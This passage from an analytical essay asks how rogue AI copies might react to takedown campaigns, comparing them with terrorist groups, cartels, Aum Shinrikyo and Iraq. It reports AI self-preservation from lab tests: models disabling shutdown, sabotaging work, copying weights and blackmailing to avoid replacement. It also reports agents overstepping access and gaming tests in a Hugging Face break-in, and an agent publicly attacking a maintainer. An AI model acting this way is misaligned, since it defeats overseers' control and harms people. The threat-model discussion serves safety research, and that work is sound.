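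Some results also hint at revenge. The groups claimed responsibility for more attacks as early as the month of the strike, and attacks on military targets rose too. The rise in attacks on civilians is weak evidence of lost restraint, which is how Rigterink interprets it, because nearly every attack in the data counts as an attack on civilians (an average of 5.06 a month, compared with 5.07 for all attacks). Any rise in total attacks would therefore also appear as a rise in attacks on civilians. Attacks on private targets, about a third of the total, are a better test, and they rose in three of the months.

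Rigterink's main result depends heavily on counting attacks by al-Qaeda's branches in Iraq, Yemen and other distant places as al-Qaeda's own. Without them, the effect disappears. The increase also came from outside Afghanistan and Pakistan. Rigterink suggests that a new leader has the most trouble controlling distant fighters, but the branches may also have had local reasons to become more violent in those months. A reviewer of Jordan's book wrote in War on the Rocks that removing Osama bin Laden had little effect on al-Qaeda's affiliates in the Sahel, which suggests that at least some branches never depended much on central control.

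The best test of lost restraint relies on fifteen successful strikes and a debatable way of counting attacks. Johnston made the same kind of comparison and found fewer attacks, though he studied different wars and counted attacks over whole years. Lost restraint still explains the splintering and the unclaimed attacks better than revenge does, and a planner should take it seriously.

### Mexico's cartels

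Fighting over succession is easier to see among cartels. Mexico's government began sending troops against drug-trafficking organisations in December 2006, and in 2009 it published a list of the 37 traffickers it most wanted. By January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) compares each municipality where the government removed a cartel figure with a weighted mix of other municipalities whose murder rates had followed the same course beforehand.

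Calderón and colleagues found that drug-related murders rose after a cartel lost its kingpin, mostly in the first six months. Murders in the rest of the population also rose, and for longer. Removing a lieutenant, who runs a cartel's business in one area, increased violence only in places on the transport network, which cartels have the most reason to fight over. Violence also spread to neighbouring municipalities. Other researchers reran the study's data and code and reproduced 13 of its 15 claims. The two failures look minor, since in both a p-value fell exactly on the threshold.

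Calderón and colleagues propose several reasons for the increase. Members fight to succeed the boss, and rival cartels move in on a weakened competitor. Local cells lose the coordination they need to move drugs long distances, so they may turn to kidnapping and extortion. This could explain why murders outside the drug trade stayed high for longer, but only if senior cartel members had been keeping the cells away from civilians.

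The cartels may also attack the state to warn it off. Violence between cartels and the state caused less than 10 per cent of the deaths in the government's records. That was too few for Calderón and colleagues to measure whether this violence rose after a leader's removal, so they can't rule out revenge against the government. But most of the killing was between cartels.

*Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2018) found that violence also rose in other places where the kingpin's organisation was present. The increase mainly affected working-age men, who are the most likely to be involved in the drug trade, so bystanders may have suffered less than the rise in murders among the general population suggests. Research by the political scientist Brian Phillips (2015) also suggested that removing leaders broke the groups apart and increased violence.

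Whether a government kills or captures a leader may also matter, though not in the same way for every kind of group. The Mexico Violence Resource Project reports that killing cartel leaders leads to more violence than arresting them. Johnston found that killing insurgent leaders made a government victory about 37 percentage points more likely, while capturing them had no clear effect.

In February 2026, Mexican special forces killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* (2026) describes a brief wave of retaliation across Mexico. The cartel spread false information to appear to be everywhere, but life returned to normal within days, even in its home state.

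A fight over succession could take longer to develop, and the article appeared in early March, too soon to show whether one would follow. The cartel works like a franchise, so many regional bosses could try to take over. The cartel itself formed in 2010, after security forces killed a leader of the Sinaloa cartel, and soon acquired rocket-propelled grenade launchers and other military-grade weapons.

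### What a partial takedown could remove from a rogue AI

If copies of one model work together and a takedown removes the one giving instructions, another copy with the same abilities can usually replace it. Copies that share a goal also have no reason to fight over which one leads. If they keep their plans in files they can all read, they start with the kind of organisation that Jordan thinks human groups develop as they grow and age. Price's finding that young groups are fragile is therefore a poor guide to how these copies would respond.

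Rogue AI agents are also less likely to avenge a lost leader. People may avenge someone they loved or admired, but one copy of an AI has no obvious attachment of this kind to another.

Lost restraint is harder to rule out. In the earlier example, fifty copies could reach a hospital, and the chance of at least one attack in a year was about 22 per cent. Suppose it was that low only because a separate coordinating copy had told the fifty to leave hospitals alone to avoid attention. If a takedown removes the coordinator and the channel it used, each copy's chance of attacking might rise from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. The chance of at least one attack would then be about 64 per cent, even though no copy is seeking revenge.

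If rogue AI copies lost their coordinator, whether they would start attacking hospitals depends on why they had been sparing them. Armed groups lose restraint when their leaders are killed or captured because foot soldiers want different things than their leaders did. Copies with the same weights and instructions may each decide on their own to spare hospitals, and would then keep doing so without the coordinator. But copies that have rewritten their own instructions may no longer agree with the coordinator, and may attack hospitals once it is gone.

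Copies that lose contact with their coordinator may also lack information it had. If the coordinator was negotiating with the defenders, a copy could lock a hospital's records without knowing that this would wreck the talks. Something similar may have happened in Pakistan. Rigterink cites reports that Hakimullah Mehsud, who led the Pakistani Taliban, was ready for peace talks when a drone strike killed him. The group then split over whether to negotiate, and its attacks rose sharply.

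Coordination also makes some attacks possible. Johnston argues that an insurgency broken into isolated cells has trouble organising large, sophisticated operations. Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022), in *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown*, found that militant groups' alliances were more likely to end after a group lost its leader, especially its founder. Cutting a channel that rogue copies share could therefore prevent an attack that needs many of them at once, but not one that a single copy can carry out alone, such as wiping a hospital's records with one command.

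Some rogue AIs could still have a leader that the others could not replace. For example, a large model that needs rare hardware might direct hundreds of smaller models on ordinary servers. Price's and Johnston's findings would then be more relevant, and removing the large model might end the whole operation. But the smaller models could have different tendencies from the large one and be worse at foreseeing the consequences of an attack. Such a group would resemble the leaders and foot soldiers that Abrahms and Potter describe more closely than a population of identical copies does.

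A fight over succession would require agents with different goals. If several rogue populations were competing for the same hijacked servers, a takedown that weakened one might lead the others to seize its machines, as cartels seize territory from a weakened rival. A hospital that owned one of those servers could suffer even if none of the agents aimed to harm it.

| Kind of population | Most relevant research | Likely effect of a partial takedown |
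|---|---|---|
| Identical copies with a shared goal and no coordinator | None of the findings on leaders | Fewer copies, with no loss of restraint and no succession fight |
| Copies that keep shared plans in many places | Jordan | Little disruption, because another copy takes over |
| Copies that differ and depend on one coordinator or channel | Abrahms and Potter; Rigterink | Fewer large attacks, but possibly more small ones |
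| Small models directed by one large model | Price; Johnston; Abrahms and Potter | Possible collapse, with a risk of unrestrained attacks first |
| Several populations competing for the same machines | Calderón and colleagues | Rivals fight over what the weakened population held |

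## Whether cornered groups and governments turn to mass killing

When a group loses its leader, most of its members still have something to fight for. Police raids on every building a group owns, or an invasion to remove a government, can leave the people in charge with nothing, which is closer to what an eradication campaign would do to a rogue AI. The best-documented group to attempt mass murder in that position is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, two days before the police planned to raid it.

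### Aum Shinrikyo before the police closed in

Aum began in 1984 as a yoga and meditation group with fifteen followers. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, came to teach that the end of the world was near and that killing the group's opponents benefited the victims' souls. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* estimates that the group had at most 10,000 members in Japan, about 1,100 of whom lived in its communes. The group had more than $1 billion in assets, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995).

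Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill large numbers of people years before the police threatened it. In February 1990 its leader, Asahara, and other members stood for parliament and lost badly. That spring the group began making biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study based partly on interviews with imprisoned members, that the group released them in Tokyo between 20 and 40 times from March to July. These attacks killed nobody and went unnoticed, and further attempts failed in 1993. Late that year the group started work on a plant that would make enough sarin, a nerve gas, for mass murder. Courts later convicted Asahara in 13 cases, including one over the plant, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice in *Other Violent Incidents*.

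In June 1994 Aum members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. Eight people died. The judges fell ill and the court postponed its verdict, and more than a year later it still had not ruled. The police suspected a local resident. Aum's leaders had therefore recently used gas to delay a court ruling and gotten away with it.

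### Three times the group feared a raid

In October 1990 the police arrested three of Aum's leaders over the fraudulent purchase of land where the group had secretly been preparing to make chemical weapons. Danzig and colleagues report that the group, expecting a raid, dismantled the equipment and removed every trace of its work.

The second scare came on 1 January 1995, when a newspaper reported traces of sarin in the soil near the group's main compound. Members spent the next two months destroying or hiding their weapons and placed a statue of the Buddha at the entrance to the sarin plant, but they kept some of the material.

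Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police waited until they could link a member of Aum to a specific crime. Fingerprints tied one to the kidnapping of a notary's official, who had died in captivity on 1 March. The police planned to raid Aum's buildings on 22 March. Asahara learned of the plan by 18 March and ordered the subway attack.

Members had two days to prepare, and the gas they made was only about half as pure as that used at Matsumoto. On the morning of 20 March, five of them released it on five trains heading for Kasumigaseki, the station beside the police headquarters and several ministries. Thirteen people died and more than 5,800 were injured, according to the ministry's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks (March 20, 1995)*. The injury figure counts everyone who received compensation. Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered severe physical harm.

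### What the attack was meant to achieve

According to the ministry, Asahara wanted to prevent the raid. The Senate subcommittee's staff learned that the Japanese police had evidence that the aim was only to disrupt the investigation and gain time to flee or destroy evidence. Danzig and colleagues suggest instead that the group wanted a catastrophe that would fulfil Asahara's prophecies and help it seize power.

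The group's behaviour fits a hope of surviving better than a wish to start a final war, though Asahara may have wanted all of this. Shortly before the attack, members helped firebomb their own Tokyo headquarters to win public sympathy. Asahara then went into hiding, denied responsibility and claimed that someone had sprayed him and his followers with poison gas. He would have had little reason to deny the attack if he thought the final war had begun.

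The attack was therefore probably a pre-emptive strike, intended to stop or delay a takedown, rather than a last resort. It wasn't a deterrent threat either, because the group never told the police what would happen if they came. These conclusions are somewhat uncertain because much of the evidence comes from members who faced the death penalty and had reason to blame the decision on Asahara, who largely refused to cooperate with the court.

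If the Tokyo gas attack was meant to delay the police raids, it failed. More than 2,500 officers raided two dozen buildings on 22 March as planned, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Tokyo Gas Attack*.

### What the group did once the raids began

By early September the police had carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 members. Attacks continued for the first three and a half months of the raids. On 30 March a gunman seriously wounded the head of the National Police Agency. The police suspected Aum, but no court ever convicted anyone. In late April, early May and July, devices meant to release poison gas turned up in or near railway stations. Experts told the Senate staff that one device could have killed at least 10,000 people, but none of the devices killed anyone.

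On 16 May, the day the police arrested Asahara, a letter bomb blew the fingers off an official's hand in the Tokyo governor's office. According to the Senate staff's account, members had posted the bomb on 11 May, so they were reacting to the police campaign as a whole or trying to distract the police from it, rather than avenging the arrest.

Aum continued its attacks after the raids, but they were smaller or failed. Senior members began to confess in May, and 80 to 90 per cent of the membership left. Those who stayed eventually renounced violence.

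### How far the raids explain the attack

The coming raid explains the date of the subway attack, and probably the choice of a station next to the police headquarters. But Aum had been attempting mass murder for five years, so the raid doesn't explain why the group had nerve gas or was willing to use it on strangers. Without the raid, Aum would probably have tried again with better weapons. Asahara's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, told Danzig's team that the group would have achieved mass production within a few years.

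Earlier police pressure had held Aum back. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig's team called the policing "remarkably lax" but found that even occasional police action made Aum shelve its weapons programmes several times. The subway attack therefore doesn't show that the police should have left the group alone.

The three scares also make a useful comparison because they involve the same leader and many of the same people. In 1990 and January 1995, Aum hid its weapons, and it could still hope to pass an inspection if it cleaned up. It attacked in March 1995, when it had only days and the police were investigating a kidnapping that had ended in a death. But other things had also changed. Asahara had moved the predicted date of the final war forward to 1995, and his mental state may have been collapsing.

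### Losing rebels and desperate states

*Battle Losses and Rebel Violence* (2007), by the political scientist Lisa Hultman, examines whether desperation generally leads rebels in civil wars to attack civilians. Hultman compared rebel groups month by month from 2002 to 2004, using data on who won each battle and how many civilians the rebels killed. Rebels killed more civilians when they were losing. Hultman argues that a group that can't beat the army can still make the war more damaging to the government by killing civilians.

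*From Loss to Looting?* (2014) offers another explanation, that rebels who have just lost men and supplies need to replace them quickly and may rob and kill civilians to do it. The TrickBot group's plan to recover its losses from hospitals was similar. Hultman also found that rebels killed more civilians when fighting democratic governments, which depend on public support. This favours the coercion explanation, since rebels short of supplies would presumably loot under any kind of government. Both explanations could be true, and in both the rebels expect to go on fighting.

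*Rebel Tactics* uses a formal model to argue that a successful counterinsurgency can increase irregular violence, such as terrorism and guerrilla attacks, by showing that the rebels are weak and reducing the number of people willing to fight in the open. A rise in small attacks may therefore mean a campaign is working. This is less likely to hold for a rogue AI, which would not have been fighting with an army in the first place.

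Governments also attack civilians out of desperation. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons for attacking civilians. One was to conquer and keep territory, which gives an invader a reason to remove the people living there. The other was desperation, when a state's losses had grown so heavy that it looked for ways to limit them and force the enemy to give up. Downes's example is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which was meant to starve the country.

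Britain was desperate to win without unbearable losses, but it was nowhere near destruction. In *Restraint or Propellant?*, Downes also reports that democracies were more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants, and killed more civilians when caught in wars of attrition. So the finding, like Hultman's, mainly concerns fighters who hope that hurting civilians will change the outcome, rather than fanatics or doomed regimes. It supports expecting reprisals more from a rogue AI that still has a chance than from one that has none.

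### Gambling for resurrection

A losing leader may keep fighting a war that the country would be better off ending. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models a leader who knows more about a war's prospects than the public does. The public can't check the leader's judgement directly, but it can remove a leader whose war goes badly. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also leaves a leader who is already losing with little reason to stop.

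Suppose a leader values staying in power at 10 and losing power at 0. Making peace now means certain removal, while fighting on has a one in ten chance of victory. The leader expects 0 from peace and 1 from fighting, so the leader keeps fighting. For the country, peace might be worth −20, victory 10 and defeat −60. Fighting on is worth −53 to the country, but the leader doesn't bear most of that loss.

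The leader's choice depends heavily on the terms of peace. If peace gave the leader an even chance of staying in power, it would be worth 5, and fighting on would make sense only if the odds of victory were better than even. Gambling for resurrection, like the earlier model of a hunted agent, can explain an attack with a small chance of success, such as Asahara's attempt to disrupt the raid, but it cannot explain an attack that has no chance of affecting the outcome.

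A population of rogue copies could have the same problem if one of them gave the orders. A coordinating copy about to lose its server might order an attack that endangered three hundred others. A coordinator that cared only about a shared goal would have no reason to risk the others just to save itself.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

In January 1991, shortly before the war over Kuwait began, US Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister and brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush. The letter warned of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Baker added that if Iraq used such weapons, the United States would aim to remove its government.

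During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells but did not use chemical weapons against the American-led coalition, though it had them and had used them earlier against Iran and its own Kurds. Saddam Hussein may have feared nuclear retaliation, or his army may have collapsed too quickly to use them. But the coalition was fighting to free Kuwait and stopped well short of Baghdad, so he also still had a government that he could lose by using them. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that missile crews had authority to fire chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons struck Baghdad, so Saddam was apparently keeping these weapons as a last resort.

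Within days of the ceasefire, Saddam Hussein faced a more immediate danger when uprisings took most of Iraq's provinces out of his control. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after 2003, reported that helicopters dropped sarin bombs on rebels in the south in March 1991. So the government used nerve gas against a revolt that might have overthrown it, after holding the gas back a few weeks earlier in a war it could survive losing. The rebels also could not retaliate in kind.

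In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with the declared aim of removing Saddam. By then Iraq had no usable stock of chemical weapons, so the invasion didn't test whether he would use them. He could still have burned Iraq's oil fields or opened its dams to flood the south, and many analysts expected him to, but his forces set only a handful of wells on fire.

This is partly because coalition troops reached the southern oil fields quickly. But in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), which draws on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi officials, Woods, Lacey and Murray found that Saddam didn't expect to lose power. He thought another uprising was the greater danger, and he wanted the country's infrastructure intact so that he could suppress one.

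Researchers do not yet have a comparable record of what Iran's leaders expected or ordered in the war with the United States and Israel that began on 28 February 2026. It is therefore too early to use that war to test how a government behaves when it thinks it will fall.

| Case | Did the leaders expect to lose everything? | Usable weapon of mass killing? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, October 1990 | Probably not | No | Removed the evidence |
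| Aum, January 1995 | Probably not, if they could hide the evidence | Yes | Destroyed or hid most of it |
| Aum, March 1995 | Probably, unless they stopped the raid | Yes, after two days' work | Attacked the subway |
| Iraq, war over Kuwait | Probably not | Yes | Burned oil wells, used no gas |
| Iraq, uprisings of March 1991 | Possibly | Yes | Used nerve gas on rebels |
| Iraq, 2003 | No, though they did | No | Burned very few wells |

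### Which of these conditions a rogue AI would meet

The two mass attacks in the table happened when leaders thought they might lose everything and had a weapon available. These conditions don't guarantee an attack. In the spring of 1945 Germany's leaders faced total defeat and had thousands of tonnes of nerve gas, yet they never used it. Historians still disagree about why.

An agent that understood the aim of an eradication campaign would normally expect to lose everything. But if the developer keeps the model's weights in storage, an agent that identifies with its weights might not see the campaign as the end. An agent could also misread its position, as Saddam did, particularly since METR found AI agents weak at strategic judgement. A population of agents might stay quiet because it wrongly expects to survive, or panic over a routine account closure when it is in little danger.

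Cornered groups rarely have time to develop a weapon, so it matters whether they already have one. Aum had money, trained scientists and five years, and most of its attacks still failed. In its last two days it could only make a weaker version of something it had made before. A rogue AI, like the criminal networks, would depend on the access it already had. But haste would handicap it less than it did Aum, because a command that wipes a hospital's records is just as effective when sent in a hurry.

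A rogue AI would also need less warning than Aum did. Aum had infiltrated the police and the military, and its leaders learned of the raid from insiders. Copies of a rogue AI running on the right systems might read the defenders' messages, and a few minutes' notice could be enough for them to act. But a warning can also lead a group to hide, as it did in Aum's first two scares, and software can hide more easily than a group with a chemical plant.

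Asahara needed people to obey him. Five members carried the gas, one of them a senior heart surgeon, and five more drove the cars. Aum had isolated or killed members who objected, and rivalry among its leaders made some of them eager to take part. Other leaders have found their subordinates less willing. When Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories and bridges in March 1945, his armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to prevent it.

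Identical copies are less likely to disagree than people are. If each of ten people independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 11 per cent. If ten copies always make the same choice, that chance is 80 per cent. This similarity could also protect the public if the model firmly refuses to harm patients. However, copies that have rewritten their instructions may differ, and a single willing copy may be enough to cause harm.

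The last condition is a motive beyond survival. Aum believed that killing outsiders was a kindness, which helped it acquire the gas and find members willing to release it. An agent that a terrorist set loose to cause damage would have such a motive from the start, but one that escaped while working on a coding task probably would not. The coding agent might still attack to stop a takedown, as Saddam's government attacked the rebels to stay in power.

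## What AI systems have done when thwarted or threatened

Criminals, rebels and dictators are only stand-ins for a rogue AI. Researchers have also observed AI systems directly, in tests where the systems faced shutdown and in a few real incidents where someone blocked what they were trying to do. Most of this evidence is about resisting shutdown. There is less about deterrent threats, very little about reprisals, and almost nothing about what an agent does after it has lost.

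### Protecting other models from shutdown

Agents in laboratory tests have lied, hidden and occasionally tried to copy themselves to avoid their own shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models also do this for each other. In its experiments, eight models were told about their past dealings with another model, which then faced shutdown. Without being asked, all eight protected the other model at least some of the time, by deliberately introducing errors into their work, disabling the shutdown process, pretending to comply or copying the other model's weights elsewhere. They most often protected models that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but they also protected models they recognised as uncooperative.

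The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If the second explanation is right and the aversion extends to people, retaliation would be less likely.

These behaviours all help to prevent a shutdown, and none punishes the person who ordered it. They still matter to a campaign because defenders will probably use AI tools to look for rogue copies, and those tools might shield the copies they find.

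### Blackmail to prevent replacement

In Anthropic's best-known shutdown tests, from 2025, a model handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* treats such blackmail as a stage between a model protecting itself from changes to its preferences and a model protecting others. The blackmail was clearly a deterrent threat, because the models threatened harm to prevent the replacement. The tests don't show whether a model would have revealed the affair once the replacement had gone ahead and it had nothing left to bargain for.

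### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

War games show how models use threats over many turns. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) found that several of the models then available tended to escalate in simplified conflicts between states. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 longer games between three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

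In every game at least one side made nuclear threats, and in 95 per cent of games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. After a nuclear-level move, which could be anything from a show of force to a strike, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the options involved some concession, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices.

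Payne calls this puzzling and suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in. The game's rules may also explain some of it, because they penalized concessions. Each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games, mostly by showing restraint while its opponents pushed forward. It won six of the eight games that ended at a fixed turn, and its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. All three all-out nuclear wars happened in games with deadlines. Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulates accidents raised its choice to the maximum.

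These late strikes were usually attempts to win, though they look like last-resort attacks. A model that was about to lose on the final turn could still reverse the result with a nuclear strike, and GPT-5.2 often took that gamble. The games couldn't have shown revenge by a defeated side, because they stopped as soon as one side had lost. The nearest thing to revenge was a threat Gemini made close to one deadline. It warned that it would launch everything at its opponent's cities, adding that "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 won that game, and neither side launched an all-out strike.

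### What playing a state shows about an agent

Nothing happens to a model playing a president if its country loses, so the model isn't defending itself and may well treat the exercise as a game. The instructions also gave each leader a character, and described one as unpredictable, fond of dramatic gestures and very tolerant of risk. Some of the aggression may therefore come from playing the assigned character. The effect of deadlines is uncertain too, because there were only 21 games and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in what was at stake.

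Two findings probably do carry over. The first is that models know how coercion works and can use it without instruction. This makes threats from a rogue AI more plausible than METR's low opinion of agents' strategic judgement might suggest. The second is that a model's earlier restraint is a poor guide to what it will do when time runs out. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not followed through on an earlier threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out strike and won.

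The objection that AI models in war games are only acting is also weaker than it looks, because agents outside war games get characters from their instructions too, and one of them attacked a real person.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his earlier contributions for evidence of hypocrisy. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, the agent complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome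 contributors".

404 Media also warns that people sometimes pose as AI agents, so it was reasonable to suspect a human author. The person running the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. But the agent's standing instructions, which Shambaugh published, were to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and to push back if humans or other AIs tried to bully it. If the anonymous account is true, which nobody can fully verify, a few lines about personality were enough to make the agent publicly attack a stranger.

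This is the closest known case to an AI agent retaliating outside a laboratory. It differs from retaliation against a takedown, because Shambaugh had only rejected some code and the agent kept running. The agent may also have been trying to change his mind rather than take revenge, since it posted the link to its attack in the same discussion where he had rejected the code.

The case is useful to a planner because so little led the agent to publish the post. It had almost nothing to lose by publishing, and an instruction written for another purpose seems to have made the difference. A stray instruction might do the same for a doomed agent that can do harm with nothing to lose.

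### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did far more damage than a blog post but had even less to do with retaliation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had unintentionally given many agents tasks they could not complete as instructed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

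METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about how the test was scored or access to the scoring system. Many also hoped to find solutions, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. None of METR's seven categories of motive involved punishing anyone, and Hugging Face had done nothing to the agents that would have given them a reason to retaliate.

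An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this sorting, and METR had no time to check its work carefully. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so it might have missed or understated a bad motive. But the agents' messages were overwhelmingly about cheating on the test, so METR's main conclusion is probably right.

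### How the agents reacted to being stopped

People interrupted the agents several times that month. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's investigation together give the following sequence.

| July 2026 | What happened to the agents | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 July | OpenAI cut off their access and wiped their message board, then restarted the tests | Newly started agents built another board |
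| 12 July | A large share of them stopped at the same moment | Probably nothing, as they seem to have had no warning |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out those still running | Some waited, and some told the others |
| 20–25 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and then shut down the main model involved | OpenAI's account mentions no reprisal |

The agents that built the second message board came from runs that began after OpenAI had cut off the earlier ones, and they probably didn't know about the cutoff. Building the board therefore probably wasn't an act of defiance, though Fortune (2026) describes it as a sign of the agents' persistence. OpenAI reports that the main model had been in training while an older message board existed, which may explain why new copies came up with the idea so quickly.

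The lockout on 13 July offers the best evidence of how agents react, because some were still running and noticed it. Of the three that METR quotes, one considered getting a new credential but decided to wait, another concluded that the service was probably overloaded, and the third told the other agents that the credential no longer worked. These excerpts don't rule out a worse reaction elsewhere. An agent that mistakes a lockout for a technical fault also has nobody to punish, so its calm is weak evidence of how it would respond if it recognised a campaign against it.

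At least one agent could have done serious damage. It found that it could restart or delete machines Hugging Face was using, and decided not to because of the ethical risks, though it kept using stolen credentials. As far as METR knows, it never deleted or restarted anything. Its restraint is mildly reassuring, but few of the other agents let ethical doubts stop them from joining the break-in.

Examples of rebuilding were easier to find than examples of revenge, as with the criminal networks. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the same internal service. Removing every copy of the earlier agents' model would not have prevented this.

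### Copies that gave up their own chances

The Hugging Face agents also provide some evidence on whether each copy would leave retaliation to the others. In several of their projects, an agent had to risk failing its own task or ending its own run to learn something only the others could use, and agents volunteered. One agreed to an experiment after another agent asked whether it would accept "permadeath". METR noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing.

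So the free-rider problem may protect the public less than it would if each copy cared only about itself. A copy that gives up its run to help others cheat on a test might also do so to help them escape a takedown. Still, many of the volunteers believed that their own tasks were already hopeless, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments dropped its own attempt after judging that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. OpenAI had also trained agents to work together in some situations, and other models may be less willing to sacrifice themselves.

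### Games in which models can pay to punish

Economists study spite and revenge with games in which players can pay to reduce each other's winnings, and researchers have begun to run these games with language models. Payne describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Google's Gemini retaliated against players that betrayed it. But retaliation in a repeated game can make the other player behave better in the next round, so Gemini may have been deterring betrayal rather than taking revenge.

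*Outraged AI* (2025) used a game in which one player divides some points unfairly and another can wipe out that player's earnings by giving up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points. The study concluded that language models gave more weight to emotion than to the points they would lose when they decided whether to punish. "Emotion" here means what the models reported about their own state, which may not correspond to anything they feel. Even so, the result suggests that the prospect of a loss may not deter a model from punishing someone.

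Other punishment by AI models isn't revenge. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players repeatedly chose how much to put into a shared pot and could then punish each other. Some models punished the most generous player. People do this too, often to get back at those who punished them earlier. But the models did it in the first round, before anyone had been punished, and being punished didn't explain whom a model punished later. An observer who saw only a later round could easily have mistaken this for retaliation.

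A game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to isolating revenge. Two players start with 100 points, and each can give the other 50, which is doubled for the recipient. The model gives and its partner doesn't, so the model has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. The game ends there, so punishing can't improve the partner's behaviour or win anything back. But losing points to a stingy partner is very different from facing eradication.

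### A test that separates prevention from revenge

The same idea would work for shutdown. Researchers could let an agent act after its shutdown has become irreversible, when it can no longer gain anything by harming someone.

Suppose an agent working for a fictional hospital learns that its run will end after twenty more actions. It gets the ability to delete the hospital's simulated patient records only after learning this, so it can't have prepared a threat or a dead man's switch in advance. It can also finish its work, write a note for whoever takes over, or do nothing. Researchers run three versions that differ only in why the run is ending and whether anyone can prevent it. The results in the table are invented.

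| Version | Can anyone stop the ending? | Deletions per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator has ordered the agent's removal but could cancel the order | Yes | 120 |
| An administrator has ordered the agent's removal and the order is final | No | 15 |
| The agent's planned time is up | No | 12 |

With these results, about 105 of the 120 deletions under the cancellable order would be attempts to prevent the shutdown. The final order produced only three more deletions than an ordinary ending, a difference that could easily be chance, so there would be no good evidence of revenge. If the final order had produced 90 deletions, revenge would be the most likely explanation. The version in which time runs out is included to detect deletions caused by mistakes or by the kind of unprovoked punishment that models showed in the shared-pot game.

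The agent must also know that no other copies of it exist and that nobody will find out why the records disappeared. An agent with surviving copies might delete the records to deter the hospital from going after those copies. Some of the Hugging Face agents similarly acted for the benefit of others when they arranged to send them information after their own runs had ended, knowing they would never see the result. Another version of the test, with surviving copies, could measure how often agents delete records for this reason.

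Researchers would find it harder to control whether the agent believes the set-up. If it keeps pleading with the administrator after the order is final, it probably still hopes to survive, so a deletion in that run is weak evidence of revenge. If it suspects a test, it may behave better than it would otherwise. Researchers could also make each deletion use up several of the remaining actions, to see how much of its own work an agent would give up to do harm. They should repeat the test with different instructions, including some like those given to the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

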